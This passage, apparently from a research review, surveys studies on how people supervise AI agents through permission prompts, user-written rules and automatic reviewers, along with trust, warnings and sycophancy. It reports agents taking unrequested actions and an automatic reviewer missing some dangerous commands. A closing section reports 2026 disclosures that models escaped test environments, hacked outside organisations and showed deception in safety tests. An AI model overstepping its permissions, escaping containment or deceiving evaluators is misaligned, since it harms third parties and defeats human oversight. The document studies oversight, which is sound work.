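People who are tired of permission prompts might be more careful if they were asked less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were not, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action. For a second group, a model let some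 actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

| | Asked every time | Model screened first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved, of those shown in a prompt | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions that went ahead, of all seven | 40% | 46% | 60% |

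Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. The group that wrote its own rules let through the most unrequested actions, and its difference from the group that saw every prompt was statistically significant. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they usually said yes when asked. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

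Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. Letting it read bank transactions is harder to excuse, yet at least 35 per cent of those asked in each group allowed it. The experiment used no real accounts, and the session took about 11 minutes, so it provides little evidence about fatigue over a working day. Assignment to the groups was also not entirely random, because Yan recruited some extra people only for the group with rules.

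The main commercial alternative is to have a model review the agent's actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents with 21 research proposals and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they had little control over. In Anthropic's study, its automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the 1,053 dangerous commands the testers saw. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

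The reviewer did less well on 52 dangerous actions from real work, mostly cases in which the agent had gone further than the user asked. It missed 17 per cent of them. In an earlier test on ordinary work, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. Anthropic accepts that switching to the reviewer could be worse for someone who checks every action carefully. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping, and it ran or paid for these tests, but the comparison with inattentive users is hard to dismiss.

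### Checking by people who trust the agent

People may check the work of an agent they trust, or approve an action without trusting the agent. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) recorded how much people trusted an AI system and how much they chose to rely on it in 392 trials. They handed over the task completely in 12 per cent of trials, chose to verify the result in 59 per cent and rejected the help in 29 per cent. Even when their trust was high, they kept control 79 per cent of the time. Only three trials combined low trust with full delegation.

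*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) detected no link between trust and checking among frequent chatbot users, but it measured each with a single question and so could have missed a weak link. Checking may be a habit or a professional duty, as when an accountant trusts a colleague but still goes over the figures.

People can also check an agent's work diligently and still miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised coding agents whose work contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often not the ones that would have revealed the defect. A company that counted their tests would have recorded active supervision even when they missed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though they were much better at finding defects on some tasks than on others.

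People may also check agents' work less carefully as they see more of it. *Waypoint* (2026) cites long-term evidence linking repeated exposure to agents' code changes with more approvals and fewer comments. The cause could be fatigue, justified trust in agents that have improved, or both.

Watching an agent live has its own drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent as it used web pages designed to manipulate users, for example by hiding terms. Supervising the agent made them less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, but it took more mental effort, and they noticed less of the manipulation because they were concentrating on the agent.

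### Telling users about safeguards and limits

Users might supervise better if they knew what an agent's safeguards do, but few experiments have tested this directly. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2 per cent said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 55.1 per cent when safeguards limited risky actions. Three interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent was in a sandbox. That is reasonable if the sandbox contains the damage, but a sandbox won't stop an agent from emailing the wrong client if the user has given it access to her email account.

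Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that somebody had tampered with. Of these participants, 97 per cent said they trusted AI agents and 75.3 per cent felt confident of noticing risks, but only 8.6 per cent noticed anything wrong. Security warnings often increased trust, apparently because people saw them as a sign of openness. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and were easy to check. Designers would have to use such interruptions sparingly, since people would soon click away frequent ones as they do other prompts. After taking part, more than 90 per cent of those who recognised the risk said they would be more cautious, but the researchers did not report whether their behaviour changed.

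A much larger experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), tested warnings about a chatbot that gave advice but didn't act. Some of the 2,610 participants saw a label disclosing that the chatbot tended to flatter its users. The label lowered trust by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but the chatbot's advice influenced people about as much as it did without the label. Other researchers found that people without programming experience often missed serious flaws in AI-written data analyses, even after an explicit warning that AI makes mistakes.

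Showing someone a specific action before it happens may do more than a general warning. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw. Trust was lowest (3.10 out of 5) after the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, and this was also the task where students most wanted the agent to ask first (4.65). Checking a final assignment before submission had higher stakes but did not cause the same drop in trust. Students were often satisfied with the agent's work but still regretted that it had acted without showing them first, which the researchers call "delegation regret". Only the email task sent anything to another person, so the study can't separate the effect of an outside audience from the effect of being unable to undo the action.

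The preference for being asked fits the experiment with the robot coach, where asking permission raised trust more than giving information did. But the students only said they wanted prompts. After using the agent daily for a year, they might approve emails as automatically as the testers approved commands.

### Disclosing that agents had escaped their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had left test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). By mid-August, Meta had made a similar disclosure, according to ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026). Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that a British safety evaluation also found agents taking unauthorised actions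 online. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had failed to notice their models' misconduct for weeks.

Nobody appears to have measured how these disclosures affected public trust. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues between June and August said "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious, but didn't say which stories. Another had stopped caring about permissions as the requests became familiar.

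A company that admits its models escaped could gain or lose trust. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the admission gives people reason to doubt the company's ability but perhaps some reason to believe in its integrity. A company that had the same problem and kept quiet would look better on both counts. Findings from outside evaluators avoid some of this unfairness because they don't depend on a company's willingness to disclose its problems.

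The incidents give people good reason to doubt that developers can reliably contain their models during tests, but they are weaker evidence about whether an agent on the designer's laptop will delete the wrong brochure. A well-calibrated user might become more careful about what an agent can reach over the internet without becoming more careful about letting it rename files.

Usage data won't easily settle the question. A week after news of Anthropic's disclosure, the company announced that new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans would use the automatic reviewer by default from 14 August. Users whose trust had fallen would have had to change a setting to go back to approving each action themselves. A rise in automatic approval that autumn could therefore be due to the new default, even if users had become more worried.
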